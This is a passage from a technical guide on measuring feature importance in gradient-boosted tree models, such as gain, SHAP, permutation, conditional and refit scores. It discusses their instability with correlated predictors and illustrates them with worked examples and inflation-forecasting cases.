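UnbiasedGBM, a training method by Zhang and colleagues, divides the data into three sets. It uses the first to find each predictor's best threshold, the second to choose among the predictors, and the third to compute the unbiased gain of the chosen split. It makes the split only if this gain is positive. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used one validation set both to choose the predictor and to compute the gain, which improved accuracy but weakened the guarantee of an unbiased score.

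They tuned each method, then compared UnbiasedGBM with the standard libraries on 60 classification data sets. They again measured AUC, this time for the models' predictions, where it is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Method | Average rank over 60 data sets (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| UnbiasedGBM | 1.72 |
| CatBoost | 2.43 |
| LightGBM | 2.85 |
| XGBoost | 3.00 |

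This comparison is evidence that avoiding splits on noise improves accuracy. It did not test whether the importance scores were right, which Zhang and colleagues examined only in the simulation and on the 14 data sets above. It also included no forecasts of a numerical outcome such as inflation.

Li and Melikechi propose a much simpler method. They add a tiny random number to every value of a categorical predictor, which gives it as many thresholds as a continuous one. In their example with X and Z, the shares of gain become equal. The noise is still in the scores, but X and Z now share it. In one simulation, the method raised the AUC of random-forest importance from 0.80 to 0.94. It made little difference to XGBoost's rankings, so it is less useful for boosted trees.

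### What a debiased gain still cannot show

Debiased gain scores each split separately, given the model at the time of that split. It does not measure how much less accurate the forecasts would be without the predictor. In the inflation model, the crude oil price could keep a high debiased gain even if a model retrained without it would forecast just as well from petrol prices. With a small learning rate, total debiased gain can also overstate the drop in error, as ordinary gain does.

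For forecasts, the choice of validation data matters more than the formula. If the analyst picks validation months at random from the training years, some will come from the two years when freight costs and inflation rose together, so freight costs get a high debiased gain even if the link has since disappeared. Twelve-month inflation figures for neighbouring months also overlap, so a split that fits a chance pattern in March may fit April as well, and a noise predictor can keep a positive score. Using validation months from after the training period reduces both problems, but the score measures how well the splits work in those months and may not hold later.

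## Why do rankings change when the same model is retrained?

Retraining a boosted model on the same data can change its importance rankings while leaving its forecasts nearly identical. This usually happens when predictors carry overlapping information. Once the trees have used one of these predictors, the others add little, so small chance differences in training determine which one ranks higher.

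### How boosting divides credit between near-copies

If we add a predictor D to the six-observation example, it may equal A in all six training observations but differ from A elsewhere. A split on either then has a gain of 54, so the choice between them depends on something arbitrary, such as the order of the columns. If the first tree splits on A, it removes the whole difference between low and high outcomes, and a later split on D would have no gain. The importance scores are then 54 for A, 0 for D and 3 for B. If the first tree splits on D instead, the scores for A and D are swapped, but the model makes the same predictions for all six observations.

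A smaller learning rate does not solve this. At a rate of 0.1, each split lowers the remaining gain of A and D equally, so they tie again at every tree. If the software always picks the first of the tied columns, that column gets the entire gain of 269 from the first 14 trees.

Real near-copies differ a little. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, work through a simplified form of boosting in which each step fits a straight line on one predictor instead of a tree. Suppose the oil and petrol prices have a correlation of 0.9, the outcome follows the oil price plus noise, and the learning rate is 0.1. Each step on the oil price removes a tenth of the remaining signal. The gains, relative to oil's gain at the first step, are:

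| Step | Gain from the oil price | Gain from the petrol price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

Every step splits on the oil price, so it gets all the credit, although the petrol price could have delivered 81% of the first improvement. Caraker and colleagues call this kind of concentration first-mover bias. In this example, though, going first gave oil no extra advantage, because its lead over petrol is the same at step 1 as at step 4. The example shows how a modest lead can give one variable all the credit. If that lead comes from the particular rows in the training sample, another sample can reverse it.

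When the outcome depends equally on both prices, the simplified model alternates between them. A step on oil lowers oil's gain by 19% and petrol's by 17%, so the next step uses petrol. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that real boosted trees break the alternation because they split at thresholds, have several levels and often use only a random subset of the predictors. A predictor that happens to be chosen for a few early splits can then gain more. The algebra does not establish this, so their argument depends on their simulations.

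### What the simulations found

Caraker and colleagues generated 5,000 observations with 50 predictors in ten groups of five. Predictors in the same group contributed equally to the outcome and, in the main comparison, had a correlation of 0.9. They measured each predictor's importance as the average size of its contribution to each prediction (its SHAP value).

One test tracked a group of five predictors as a single model grew. Each should have received 20% of the group's importance, but the top predictor's share kept rising as trees were added. Its share stayed flat when the same number of trees was split among independently trained models and the scores were averaged.

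They also repeated the whole procedure 50 times with new data and measured stability as the average rank correlation between pairs of runs, where 1 means identical rankings. One of the methods was their own, DASH, which trains 200 models with varied settings, keeps a diverse set of accurate ones and averages their SHAP values.

| Method | Stability at correlation 0 | Stability at correlation 0.9 |
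|---|---|---|
| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 |
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.958 |
| Average over 30 models with different random seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 |

The tuned model and the very large one become less stable as correlation rises, but the averages do not. Even without correlation, though, the very large model is less stable than the tuned one by 0.017, nearly as large a gap as the 0.020 at a correlation of 0.9. It also predicted worse, with a typical error of 0.73 against 0.61, so overfitting probably explains much of its instability.

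The differences in the table look small because a rank correlation over 50 predictors can stay high even when the top predictors change. At a correlation of 0.9, the overlap between the top five predictors in two runs was about 0.55 for the tuned model, 0.86 for DASH and 0.92 for the average over seeds.

Results on real data varied far more. Caraker and colleagues used a breast cancer data set with 30 measurements of cell nuclei. In it, 21 pairs of predictors have a correlation above 0.9 because radius, perimeter and area all describe size. They kept the data fixed and changed only the seeds. The best tuned model had a stability of 0.376. Averaging over seeds raised stability to 0.862, and DASH raised it to 0.925. Choosing the best of 200 models instead of 30 lowered the tuned model's stability to 0.339, because the winning settings changed from run to run. On California house prices, where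 predictors overlap less, the tuned model reached 0.969 and DASH did not improve on it significantly.

A random forest, whose trees do not depend on one another, scored 0.922 on the breast cancer data. *Understanding the regulation of star formation within TNG100 galaxies on kpc-scales* (2026) likewise reports that XGBoost's importance scores varied more between runs than a random forest's. However, the forest in that study gave more credit to the dominant predictor. When every split can choose among all predictors, a forest repeatedly picks the strongest one, so its importance scores can be stable even when they are unevenly distributed among the predictors.

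### Many good models, many rankings

Statisticians call the set of models that predict almost equally well a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* defines the set as all models in a chosen class whose loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. It defines model class reliance as the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a predictor among these models.

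In the six-observation example, swapping the values of A across all pairs of observations raises the mean squared error of the model that splits on A from 0.17 to 21.8, so this model's reliance on A is 131. The model that splits on D never uses A, so its reliance on A is 1, which means no reliance. The ranges for A and D therefore both run from 1 to at least 131.

A low upper end means that no good model relies much on the predictor, so an analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. A high lower end means that every good model in the class relies heavily on it. The range for A supports neither conclusion. The range also depends on the choice of ε. B is noise, but both models have a reliance of 8.2 on it because the calculation uses the training data. If the analyst tolerates 0.5 more mean squared error, the model without B joins the set and the lower end for B drops to 1.

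Separate ranges also don't show that a good model needs either A or D. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) records each good model's reliance on all predictors together, so an analyst can see that models relying more on A rely less on D.

The full range is hard to find for complicated models. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* gives procedures for linear and kernel models, and *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) cites later work that derives the range for random forests. For boosted trees, an analyst can retrain many times with different seeds and report the observed range, but this probably understates the full range because changing the seed reaches only some of the good models. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* adds that such ranges can shift when the data change slightly.

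### The impossibility theorem

In a second paper, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of overlapping predictors can have all of three properties:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives one predictor more importance than another, the ranking puts it higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
- **Complete:** for every pair of predictors, the ranking puts one above the other.

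The theorem assumes that for any two predictors in a correlated group, some model gives the first more importance and another gives it less. The model that splits on A and the model that splits on D are such a pair. A complete ranking must put one predictor above the other, say A above D. A stable ranking must then put A above D for both models. But the model that splits on D gives D more importance, so a faithful ranking must put D above A for that model, which is a contradiction. Ranking D above A leads to the same contradiction for the model that splits on A.

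This core result needs no assumption about boosting, SHAP or the strength of the correlation. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The result is modest, however, because one model that ranks the features differently is enough to make a ranking unstable in this sense. The theorem therefore doesn't show how often rankings change in practice.

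The paper's numerical bounds depend on much stronger assumptions. According to one bound, boosting favours the first predictor chosen over a correlated one by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. The factor is 5.3 when ρ is 0.9. The derivation assumes that importance is proportional to the number of splits and that each split captures all the signal available to it. In XGBoost simulations with ρ at 0.9, the ratio of split counts was only 2.0 for trees with one split, 1.3 for trees of depth 3 and 1.9 for depth 6. Caraker and colleagues themselves treat the bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions.

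When a model is retrained, either of two correlated predictors is equally likely to rank higher only if they are equally important. The flip rate measures how often retrained models disagree about the order of a pair, and cannot exceed 50%. In the breast cancer data, it was 48% for two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98, but 2% for another pair with a correlation of 0.82 and clearly different importance. In loan data from Lending Club, three correlated pairs never changed order.

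### How often do rankings flip?

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public data sets to see how common the problem is. They counted a data set as unstable if more than 10% of its models reversed the more common ranking of at least one pair of predictors with a correlation above 0.5. Of the 77 data sets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among data sets with fewer than 20 predictors and 93% among those with 20 or more.

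The 68% counts every data set in which at least two predictors swap places, even near the bottom of the ranking. The paper's introduction incorrectly presents it as the share of data sets in which the "most important feature" changes. Data sets with more predictors have more pairs that could flip, which must explain part of the jump to 93%.

Permutation importance was less stable than SHAP on the breast cancer data. Of the 435 pairs of predictors, 91% had a flip rate above 10% under permutation importance, compared with 41% under SHAP. Nearly all the pairs that were unstable under SHAP were also unstable under permutation importance. Caraker and colleagues attribute the gap to the greater variance of permutation scores. But part of the instability came from the test data, because each seed also changed which patients were used to compute the scores. In a related SHAP experiment, fixing the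 test set reduced the share of unstable pairs from 37% to 23%.

Balfaqih and Arief (2026) report more reassuring results in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*. They predicted whether 5,964 medical shipments went by air or by surface transport. They retrained each model 20 times, with a new seed and data split each time, and ranked 47 predictors by SHAP. For every pair of runs, they divided the number of predictors in both top fives by the number in either. This overlap averaged 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for a random forest. Sharing four of five predictors gives 0.67 and sharing all five gives 1, so two runs typically shared at least four.

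The full rankings were less consistent, with average rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.79, because many of the 47 predictors had almost no importance and their order was mostly noise. A stable top five was also easier to get with this data because only four predictors were numerical, and all four ranked high in the tree models. The other 43 were yes-or-no indicators. Different types of model agreed much less about the top five, with an average overlap of 0.44, although their accuracies were within four percentage points of one another.

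Retraining with new seeds tests only how XGBoost's random sampling changes the ranking. If XGBoost samples neither rows nor columns, every seed produces the same model, so the ranking looks stable. Caraker and colleagues turned off this sampling and trained 50 models, each on a different random 80% of the rows. They still found 45 unstable pairs, compared with 67 when XGBoost did the sampling. Walk-forward evaluation changes the training data at every refit, so the oil and petrol prices can swap ranks from one month to the next even without random sampling.

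### Averaging, ties and group scores

The simplest remedy is to retrain the model with different seeds and average each predictor's score. In the six-observation example, if half the models split on A and half on D, the averages are 27 for A, 27 for D and 3 for B. The variance of the average over M independent models is proportional to 1/M.

Some pairs need a lot of models. Let Δ be the average difference between two predictors' scores and σ its standard deviation across retrained models. To keep the chance of the wrong order below 5%, Caraker and colleagues calculate that the analyst needs about

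M = 2.71·σ²/Δ²

For the two size measurements in the breast cancer data, this is about 120 models. Averages of 25 models still had a flip rate of 30%. The rate was zero for averages of 50, but only 50 models were available, so presumably every such average was the same.

Average importance describes what models of this kind tend to use, which may differ from what the forecaster's own model uses. If the forecasting model splits only on A, an error in the data for D cannot affect its forecasts, even though D has an average score of 27. Averaging can also raise the importance of a predictor that is only correlated with the one that affects the outcome. In a simulation with two predictors correlated at 0.9, only one of which affected the outcome, the predictor with no effect received 6.8% of the importance from a single tuned model, 7.4% from the average over seeds and 8.9% from DASH. Averaging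 also does not remove a bias that all the models share, such as inflated gain scores for predictors with many values.

Reporting ties instead gives up a complete ranking. The analyst trains several models, divides the average difference between two predictors' scores by its standard error, and calls the predictors tied if the result is below 1.96. In one of Caraker and colleagues' simulations, a method that left predictors with overlapping confidence intervals unranked had a flip rate of at most 3.1%, but it ranked only about 22 of 40 pairs. A tie can mean that the analyst trained too few models, and with enough models even a trivial difference becomes significant.

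Ties are a problem when someone needs a single answer. In a simulated lending system with five correlated income measures, the main reason given to 43% of rejected applicants depended on which of 25 models the lender used. Reporting two tied reasons is more accurate, but the applicant still doesn't know which one to work on.

A third option is to score overlapping predictors as a group. A and D have a combined gain of 54 whichever one the trees use. *Multi-Dimensional Entropy for Vibration Measurement Data Quality Assessment and Erroneous Signal Identification* (2026), a study of faulty vibration signals from wind turbines, reports a similar result for LightGBM trained with ten seeds. The split-based importance shares of two closely related signal measures ranged from 0.56 to 0.90 and from 0.003 to 0.31, but their sum stayed between 0.86 and 0.91.

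Analysts can add up gains within a group, but for permutation importance they have to shuffle the group's columns together. Otherwise, a model that uses both oil and petrol prices can partly make up for the shuffled one with the other. Analysts also have to decide which features belong in the group. Oil and petrol prices belong together, but freight costs depend on fuel too, and including them would change the score. A forecaster can't tell from a high group score whether to keep paying for both price series or if one would be enough.

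## What does permutation importance measure, and when does it mislead?

Permutation importance is the rise in a trained model's loss after shuffling one predictor's values across observations. It avoids two weaknesses of gain because it can use data not used in training and is in the same units as the forecast error. But it measures how much worse one particular model performs with shuffled values, which can differ a lot from how much the predictor improves the forecasts.

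### The algorithm

The procedure in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a page of the library's user guide, amounts to three steps:

1. Compute the model's loss, L, on a data set.
2. Shuffle the values of predictor j, leave the other columns and the outcomes in place, and compute the loss again with the same model.
3. Repeat the shuffle K times, which gives the losses L₁ to L_K, and compare their average with L.

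importance of j = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_K)/K − L

The repeats matter because the result of a single shuffle depends on chance. In the six-observation example, one shuffle of B can raise the mean squared error by anything from 0 to 2, depending on which two observations end up with B = 1.

Permutation importance can be computed on training data or held-out data. Scikit-learn's documentation recommends held-out data for finding the predictors that help a model generalise, because a predictor that scores high only on the training data may cause overfitting. It also warns that a predictor with a low score in a bad model could be very important in a good one, so the analyst should check the model's accuracy first.

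The analyst also has to choose a loss. The guide's example shuffles each predictor in a linear model of diabetes progression 30 times and lists only those whose average score is more than two standard deviations above zero. Four predictors make the list with R², the share of variance explained. With mean absolute percentage error, the patient's sex drops off and three remain. A forecaster should use the loss that others will use to judge the forecasts.

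### What the score equals in an additive model

If every tree has a single split, as in the two-tree example, the model's prediction is a constant plus a separate contribution from each predictor. Let f be predictor j's contribution, centred so that it averages zero, and let r be the outcome minus the rest of the prediction. The model's error is then r − f. After a shuffle, each observation has a contribution f′ that belongs to a randomly chosen observation, and its squared error changes by

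(r − f′)² − (r − f)² = 2·r·f − 2·r·f′ + f′² − f²

Now average this over all observations and all shuffles. The last two terms cancel, because shuffling only rearranges the contributions. The term with r·f′ averages zero, because f′ has no connection to r and averages zero itself. This leaves

importance = 2 · average of r·f = 2·Cov(r, f)

The derivation works even if the predictors are correlated. If they are independent, the rest of the prediction is uncorrelated with the contribution f, so the formula simplifies to 2·Cov(y, f), where y is the outcome. In *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013) derive an equivalent covariance formula for a model that has learned the true additive relationship, and show that the importance is then 2·Var(f).

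In the example, A's contributions are −3 and +3, as before, and the values of r for the six observations are −3.5, −2.5, −3, 2.5, 3.5 and 3. Their products add up to 54 and average 9, so A's permutation importance on the training data is twice that, or 18. For B, the products add up to 3 and average 0.5, so its importance is 1. The ratio is 18 to 1, the same as for gain, because 54 and 3 are the same sums that produced the gains. The sums match because each predictor has only one split, the learning rate is 1, and the contributions of A and B are uncorrelated.

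The procedure in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* never gives an observation its own value back, which raises the scores to 21.6 for A and 1.2 for B. The reliances of 131 and 8.2 in the previous section are based on these scores. The choice of loss matters more than this difference in shuffling. With absolute error instead of squared error, A scores 2.83 and B scores 0.56, so B's share of the total rises from 5% to 16%.

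### A score of zero can hide harm

Suppose that in new data A still splits the cases into two groups of equal size, with outcomes that average 2 in one and 8 in the other. B equals 1 in a third of cases and is unrelated to the outcome.

| Predictor | Gain | Permutation, training data | Permutation, new data | Refit, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

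The permutation scores on new data are expected values. B's score is 0 because its real values predict no better than shuffled ones. But the model's adjustments for B still add 0.5 to the expected squared error, with or without shuffling. A model retrained without B would not make these adjustments, so B's refit importance is −0.5. A forecaster who takes the zero to mean that B is harmless would keep a predictor that makes the forecasts worse. Methods that divide the out-of-sample loss among the predictors can show this harm directly.

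A's score of 18 is also twice as much as the squared error would rise without A. Shuffling A puts half the observations in the wrong group, where the prediction is off by 6 and the squared error rises by 36, so the average rise is 18. Without A, the model would predict about 5 for everyone, which is off by only 3, so the squared error would rise by about 9.

The additive model allows a general comparison. Replacing a predictor's contribution with its average changes the mean squared error by

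2·Cov(r, f) − Var(f)

so the benefit of the contribution is its permutation importance minus its variance. For A this is 18 − 9 = 9, and for B it is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

A predictor can therefore have a clearly positive score and still make the forecasts worse. Suppose A's link to the target weakens, so that the two groups now average 4 and 6 instead of 2 and 8, while the model still predicts 2 and 8. Cov(r, f) is now 3, so A's permutation importance is 6, but its benefit is 6 − 9 = −3. The forecasts would be better if the model ignored A, even though shuffling A makes them worse still. In general, a contribution does harm once the true effect falls below half of what the model learned. This matters in practice because economic relationships often weaken after training.

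Permutation importance can be negative when a model reverses the link between a predictor and the outcome. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* notes that in many such cases there is another model that ignores the predictor and predicts at least as well.

### Shuffling creates cases that never occur

Predictor D equalled A in every training observation. Shuffling A gives about half the observations a combination absent from the training data, either A = 0 and D = 1 or the reverse. In these cases, a model that splits only on A follows A, one that splits only on D follows D, and one that relies equally on both predicts 5. All three make the same predictions on real data, so the loss after shuffling depends on predictions that the training data did not determine.

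*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) argues that this extrapolation explains many misleading permutation scores. In one of its examples, a model includes both sex and pregnancy, so shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men.

Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that was the sum of ten predictors with known coefficients, plus a little noise. Predictors 1 to 5 all had a coefficient of 1, and predictor 9 had 1.2. When the predictors were uncorrelated, permutation importance ranked them correctly for random forests, neural networks and linear models. They then gave predictors 1 and 2 a correlation of 0.9. The ranking stayed correct for the linear models, but the forests and neural networks placed these two above predictors 3 to 5, and frequently above predictor 9 as well. More data reduced the problem, but at high correlations it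 remained even with 5,000 observations.

A smaller simulation shows how trees cause this. The outcome depended only on predictor 1, but predictor 2 had a correlation of 0.9 with predictor 1. The data therefore formed a narrow diagonal band, with nothing in the corners where one predictor is high and the other low. Near the band, the forest's predictions followed predictor 1. In an empty corner, a tree has to use a leaf that extends from one end of the band or the other, depending on where it happened to split, so the predictions there also changed with predictor 2. Shuffling moved many observations into those corners, which made the irrelevant predictor seem important.

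Hooker and Mentch did not test boosted trees. Boosted trees make predictions for feature combinations missing from the training data in the same way, so they should have the same problem, though its size could differ.

### Does correlation raise or lower the score?

The scikit-learn documentation warns of nearly the opposite problem, that correlated predictors score too low because the model can still use one when the other is shuffled. Its example is a random forest trained on the breast cancer data from the previous section. Shuffling any one of the 30 overlapping measurements hurts the model's performance so little that none of them seems important.

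Both effects are real, and they come from holding different things constant. Gregorutti and colleagues consider two predictors that each have a correlation of τ with the outcome and a correlation of c with each other. With normally distributed variables and an outcome variance of 1, each predictor's importance is

2·(τ/(1 + c))²

If τ is 0.6, each predictor scores 0.72 when the two are uncorrelated, but only 0.20 when c is 0.9. An independent third predictor with a correlation of only 0.4 with the outcome scores 0.32, so it then ranks above both. The pair's scores fall because the model splits their shared information between them, giving each a smaller coefficient. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, the coefficients stay the same, so the correct scores do too, but extrapolation makes the estimates too high. An analyst with real data usually can't tell which effect is larger.

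Scikit-learn's documentation suggests grouping correlated predictors into clusters and keeping one from each. Neupane and Griva (2025), in *An extreme Gradient Boosting (XGBoost) Trees approach*, did this with 110 predictors of unlawful insider trading. Their data had 3,984 transactions, half of them unlawful, and XGBoost classified about 99% correctly. Return on assets and total volatility ranked near the top by gain, while the ratio of debt to equity and excess returns ranked high by permutation importance. After clustering, the top predictors included the share's sensitivity to the market and whether the insider was a company director.

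Neupane and Griva consider the last ranking the most reliable, but the true importances are unknown, so the data cannot confirm this. The last ranking also covers fewer predictors, each representing a whole cluster, so choosing different representatives could have put different predictors at the top.

### Conditional permutation

Conditional permutation importance avoids impossible cases by drawing new values that are plausible given the other predictors. For example, a month with expensive petrol would get a different oil price, but still a high one. The score is again the rise in loss with the model left unchanged. It estimates how much the model relies on information in the predictor that the other predictors lack.

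The difficulty is finding plausible values. A simple way is to predict the oil price from the other predictors, shuffle the prediction errors (the residuals) among the months and add them back. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, show that this can still create values outside the range of the data. They change the scale first:

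1. Replace each value with the value at the same rank position in a standard normal distribution, so that the median becomes 0 and the 97.5th percentile becomes about 1.96.
2. Predict the transformed predictor from the other transformed predictors.
3. Shuffle the residuals and add them to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

The last step cannot produce an oil price outside the observed range. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new values have the same joint distribution with the other predictors as the real ones, provided that after step 1 the predictors depend on each other as they would in a normal distribution (a Gaussian copula). Oil and petrol prices that move together only during crises would break this assumption. A yes-or-no predictor such as a recession indicator is also awkward, because all its values share two rank positions.

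They tested the method on Hooker and Mentch's ten-predictor simulation, with 2,000 training observations, 2,000 new ones and 50 repetitions. With uncorrelated predictors, the correct score for predictors 1 and 2 is 0.167. At a correlation of 0.9, the correct conditional score is only 0.033, lower than the 0.044 for a predictor with half their coefficient. Ordinary shuffling left the scores of predictors 1 and 2 near the uncorrelated level for linear models and neural networks, and raised them for random forests. The new method brought the scores close to the correct values for linear models and neural networks. The forests' scores also moved towards the correct values, but varied more. The forests were also less accurate, explaining 85% of the variance in new data, compared with 99% for the other two.

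Extrapolation caused much larger errors in a linear regression of Boston house prices that included interactions between pairs of predictors. Ordinary shuffling gave one predictor, the share of land zoned for large plots, a score of about 220. The variance of the prices is 84, so the shuffled predictions were far worse than guessing the average price for every house. The new method gave the same predictor a score of 0.72. A random forest's scores changed much less, probably because its predictions are averages of training outcomes and cannot leave their range. Boosted trees add up leaf values, which also limits how far off their predictions can be. For tree models, then, the main danger is a wrong ranking more than absurdly large scores.

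### Refitting, and why two near-copies can both score zero

Refit importance avoids impossible cases by removing the predictor and training a new model. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* calls it "algorithm reliance", because it compares two models and so describes the training procedure rather than either model. Hooker and Mentch describe a variant that shuffles the column before retraining instead of removing it, so both models have the same number of predictors.

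They used this variant on hourly bicycle rentals, with a random forest and 14 predictors. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled it in the finished model, but quite low when they retrained the forest on the shuffled column. Season and other weather data probably made up for the lost temperature information.

Refitting takes a lot of computation. A walk-forward evaluation with 12 predictors and 120 monthly refits requires 1,440 extra models. Refitting also adds random variation, so small refit scores need averaging over several seeds.

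Hooker and Mentch relate the scores for linear models. Let β be a predictor's coefficient and V the variance it has left once the other predictors are known. Per observation, conditional permutation gives about 2·β²·V, refitting gives β²·V, and ordinary permutation gives 2·β² times the predictor's full variance. If two predictors have a correlation of 0.9, V is 19% of the full variance, and at 0.99 it is 2%. At 0.99, each predictor's conditional score is therefore only about 2% of its ordinary permutation score, however large its coefficient is.

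With A and D, the overlap is complete. If D still equals A in the new data, the scores are:

| Method | A | D | A and D together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, model that uses only A | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Permutation, model that uses A and D equally | 4.5 | 4.5 | 18 |
| Conditional permutation, either model | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Refit, either model | 0 | 0 | 9 |

In the third row, A's conditional score is 0 for the model that uses only A, even though that model's forecasts depend on A more than on anything else. The score is 0 because A cannot vary once D, a column the model never uses, is held fixed. The zeros correctly show that the forecaster could drop either column alone, but a forecaster who took them as a reason to drop both would raise the mean squared error by 9.

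Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, object to conditional scores for this reason. They consider underestimating an important predictor as serious as extrapolating. In a linear model, a one-unit change in a predictor moves the prediction by the same amount whatever its correlations, and they think its importance should reflect that. They add that a correlation in the training data may break later. If a government cuts petrol tax while crude oil gets more expensive, the "impossible" combination occurs, and it matters which of the two prices the model uses. A forecaster who wants to know how a wrong oil figure would affect the forecasts also needs the ordinary score. The conditional or refit score is the better guide to which data to keep buying, as long as the analyst also scores overlapping series as a group.

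### Marginal and conditional importance

So far these scores describe particular models or training procedures. It is also possible to define importance for the data themselves, using the best predictions that anyone could make. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, write R(S) for the lowest expected loss achievable with a set of predictors S. Two of their definitions are

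marginal importance of j = R(no predictors) − R(j alone)

conditional importance of j = R(all except j) − R(all)

Marginal importance is what a predictor offers on its own, and conditional importance is what it adds to the other predictors. A and D each have a marginal importance of 9 and a conditional importance of 0. Refit importance estimates conditional importance, which cannot itself be negative because the best model could always ignore a predictor. B's refit score of −0.5 is negative because the fitted model is not the best one.

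Interactions reverse the pattern, as in the earlier example with two switches, where the outcome is 1 when exactly one switch is on. Neither switch predicts the outcome alone, so both have a marginal importance of 0. Once one switch is known, the other determines the outcome, so both have a conditional importance of 0.25, the full variance of the outcome. If a model has learned the rule, shuffling either switch makes half its predictions wrong, so each has a permutation importance of 0.5. By contrast, nearly all the gain went to whichever switch the trees split on second.

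Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested how well different models recover the true importance of predictors. They ran 50 simulations in each of 48 settings, which varied the sample size (200 or 1,000), the number of predictors (10 or 50), the correlation within pairs of predictors (0, 0.5 or 0.9) and the shape of the relationship. The models included three boosting libraries and TabPFN-3, a neural network trained in advance on many tables that takes the training data as context instead of fitting new parameters. To estimate conditional importance, they refitted each model without one predictor at a time. The table shows the average rank correlation between estimated and true importance, excluding pure-noise predictors.

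| Model | Linear relationship | Nonlinear | Interactions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| LightGBM | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| CatBoost | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Refit importance from boosted trees matches the true order of the predictors fairly well in simple settings, but less well when predictors interact. The study did not test permutation importance.

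Boosted trees estimated marginal importance badly in the settings with only interactions. Every true value was zero, but the absolute scores from XGBoost added up to 6.5 times the variance of the outcome. The total was 2.1 times the variance for LightGBM, 1.7 for CatBoost and 0.07 for TabPFN-3. To save computation, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen chose the number of trees and other settings once, using all predictors, and reused them for the single-predictor models. They acknowledge that this can cause overfitting and that separate tuning might change the comparison. Removing one predictor out of 50 changes the problem much less than removing 49, but an analyst who refits should still retune, or at least let the software choose the number of trees again.

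### Lags, blocks and short test periods

Forecasting models often include several past values, or lags, of the same series. Neighbouring lags are usually nearly equal, so shuffling one of them can produce an unrealistic history, such as inflation of 2%, then 9%, then 2% again.

A linear example allows exact scores. Suppose inflation, measured from its average, follows the rule

inflation = 1.4 × last month − 0.5 × the month before + noise

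and a model has learned this rule. Neighbouring months then have a correlation of 0.93. If the variance of inflation is 1, the scores are:

| Predictor | Permutation | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Last month | 3.92 | 0.25 |
| The month before | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Both together | 1.81 | 0.90 |

Shuffling last month's value raises the error more than twice as much as shuffling both lags, because the rule extends recent movements and a shuffled value next to a real one looks like a large jump. The rise of 3.92 is also nearly four times the error of forecasting the average every month. Boosted trees would give a smaller number because their forecasts are less extreme, but they would still be tested on the same unreal histories. The refit column has the opposite problem of making each lag alone seem nearly dispensable, although together they explain 90% of the variance.

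Shuffling the lags as a group gives each month the complete set of lags from another month. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable check they know of for correlated predictors is to remove or shuffle pairs together and then retrain the model. They note that the joint score can't be inferred from the predictors' individual scores.

In block shuffling, a related method, the analyst cuts the series into blocks of, say, 12 months, reorders the blocks and then rebuilds the lags. With two lags, only one month in 12 gets lag values from two different blocks. Rebuilding the lags is essential because reordering a finished column in blocks still gives each row a value that does not fit its other lags, so the expected score is almost the same as with ordinary shuffling.

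Neither method keeps inflation consistent with the other predictors. If wages have trended upwards, a shuffle can put wages from 2015 next to prices from 2025. Using growth rates instead of levels reduces this problem, and swapping values only between the same calendar months preserves seasonal patterns.

Short test periods are harder to fix. The error bars from repeated shuffles show only how much the score depends on the shuffle, so they can be narrow even when the test months are unusual. B, for example, has an expected score of 0 on new data. If the noise in the outcome has a variance of 0.8, B's score averaged over every possible shuffle still has a standard deviation of about 0.26 across tests of 24 independent months, and about 0.08 across tests of 240.

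A better interval uses the monthly results. For each test month, the analyst averages the loss over the shuffles and subtracts the original loss. The mean of these differences is the permutation importance, and their spread shows how much it depends on which months are in the test. If the differences are independent, the standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of months, but in monthly series they rarely are. If each difference has a correlation of 0.6 with the one before, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each additional month between them, 24 months provide about as much information as six independent ones, and the standard error is about twice what the formula gives.

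The analyst can allow for this with a block bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples runs of consecutive months with replacement and recomputes the mean. For twelve-month inflation, the runs should last at least a year because neighbouring figures overlap. A two-year test contains only two separate runs of that length, too few for a useful interval. Ten years of walk-forward forecasts contain ten, but the score then averages over many retrained models and over periods in which a predictor's link to inflation may have changed. Plotting the monthly differences in order can show whether a high score comes from the whole decade or from a few crisis months.

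## What do partial dependence plots show that an importance score does not?

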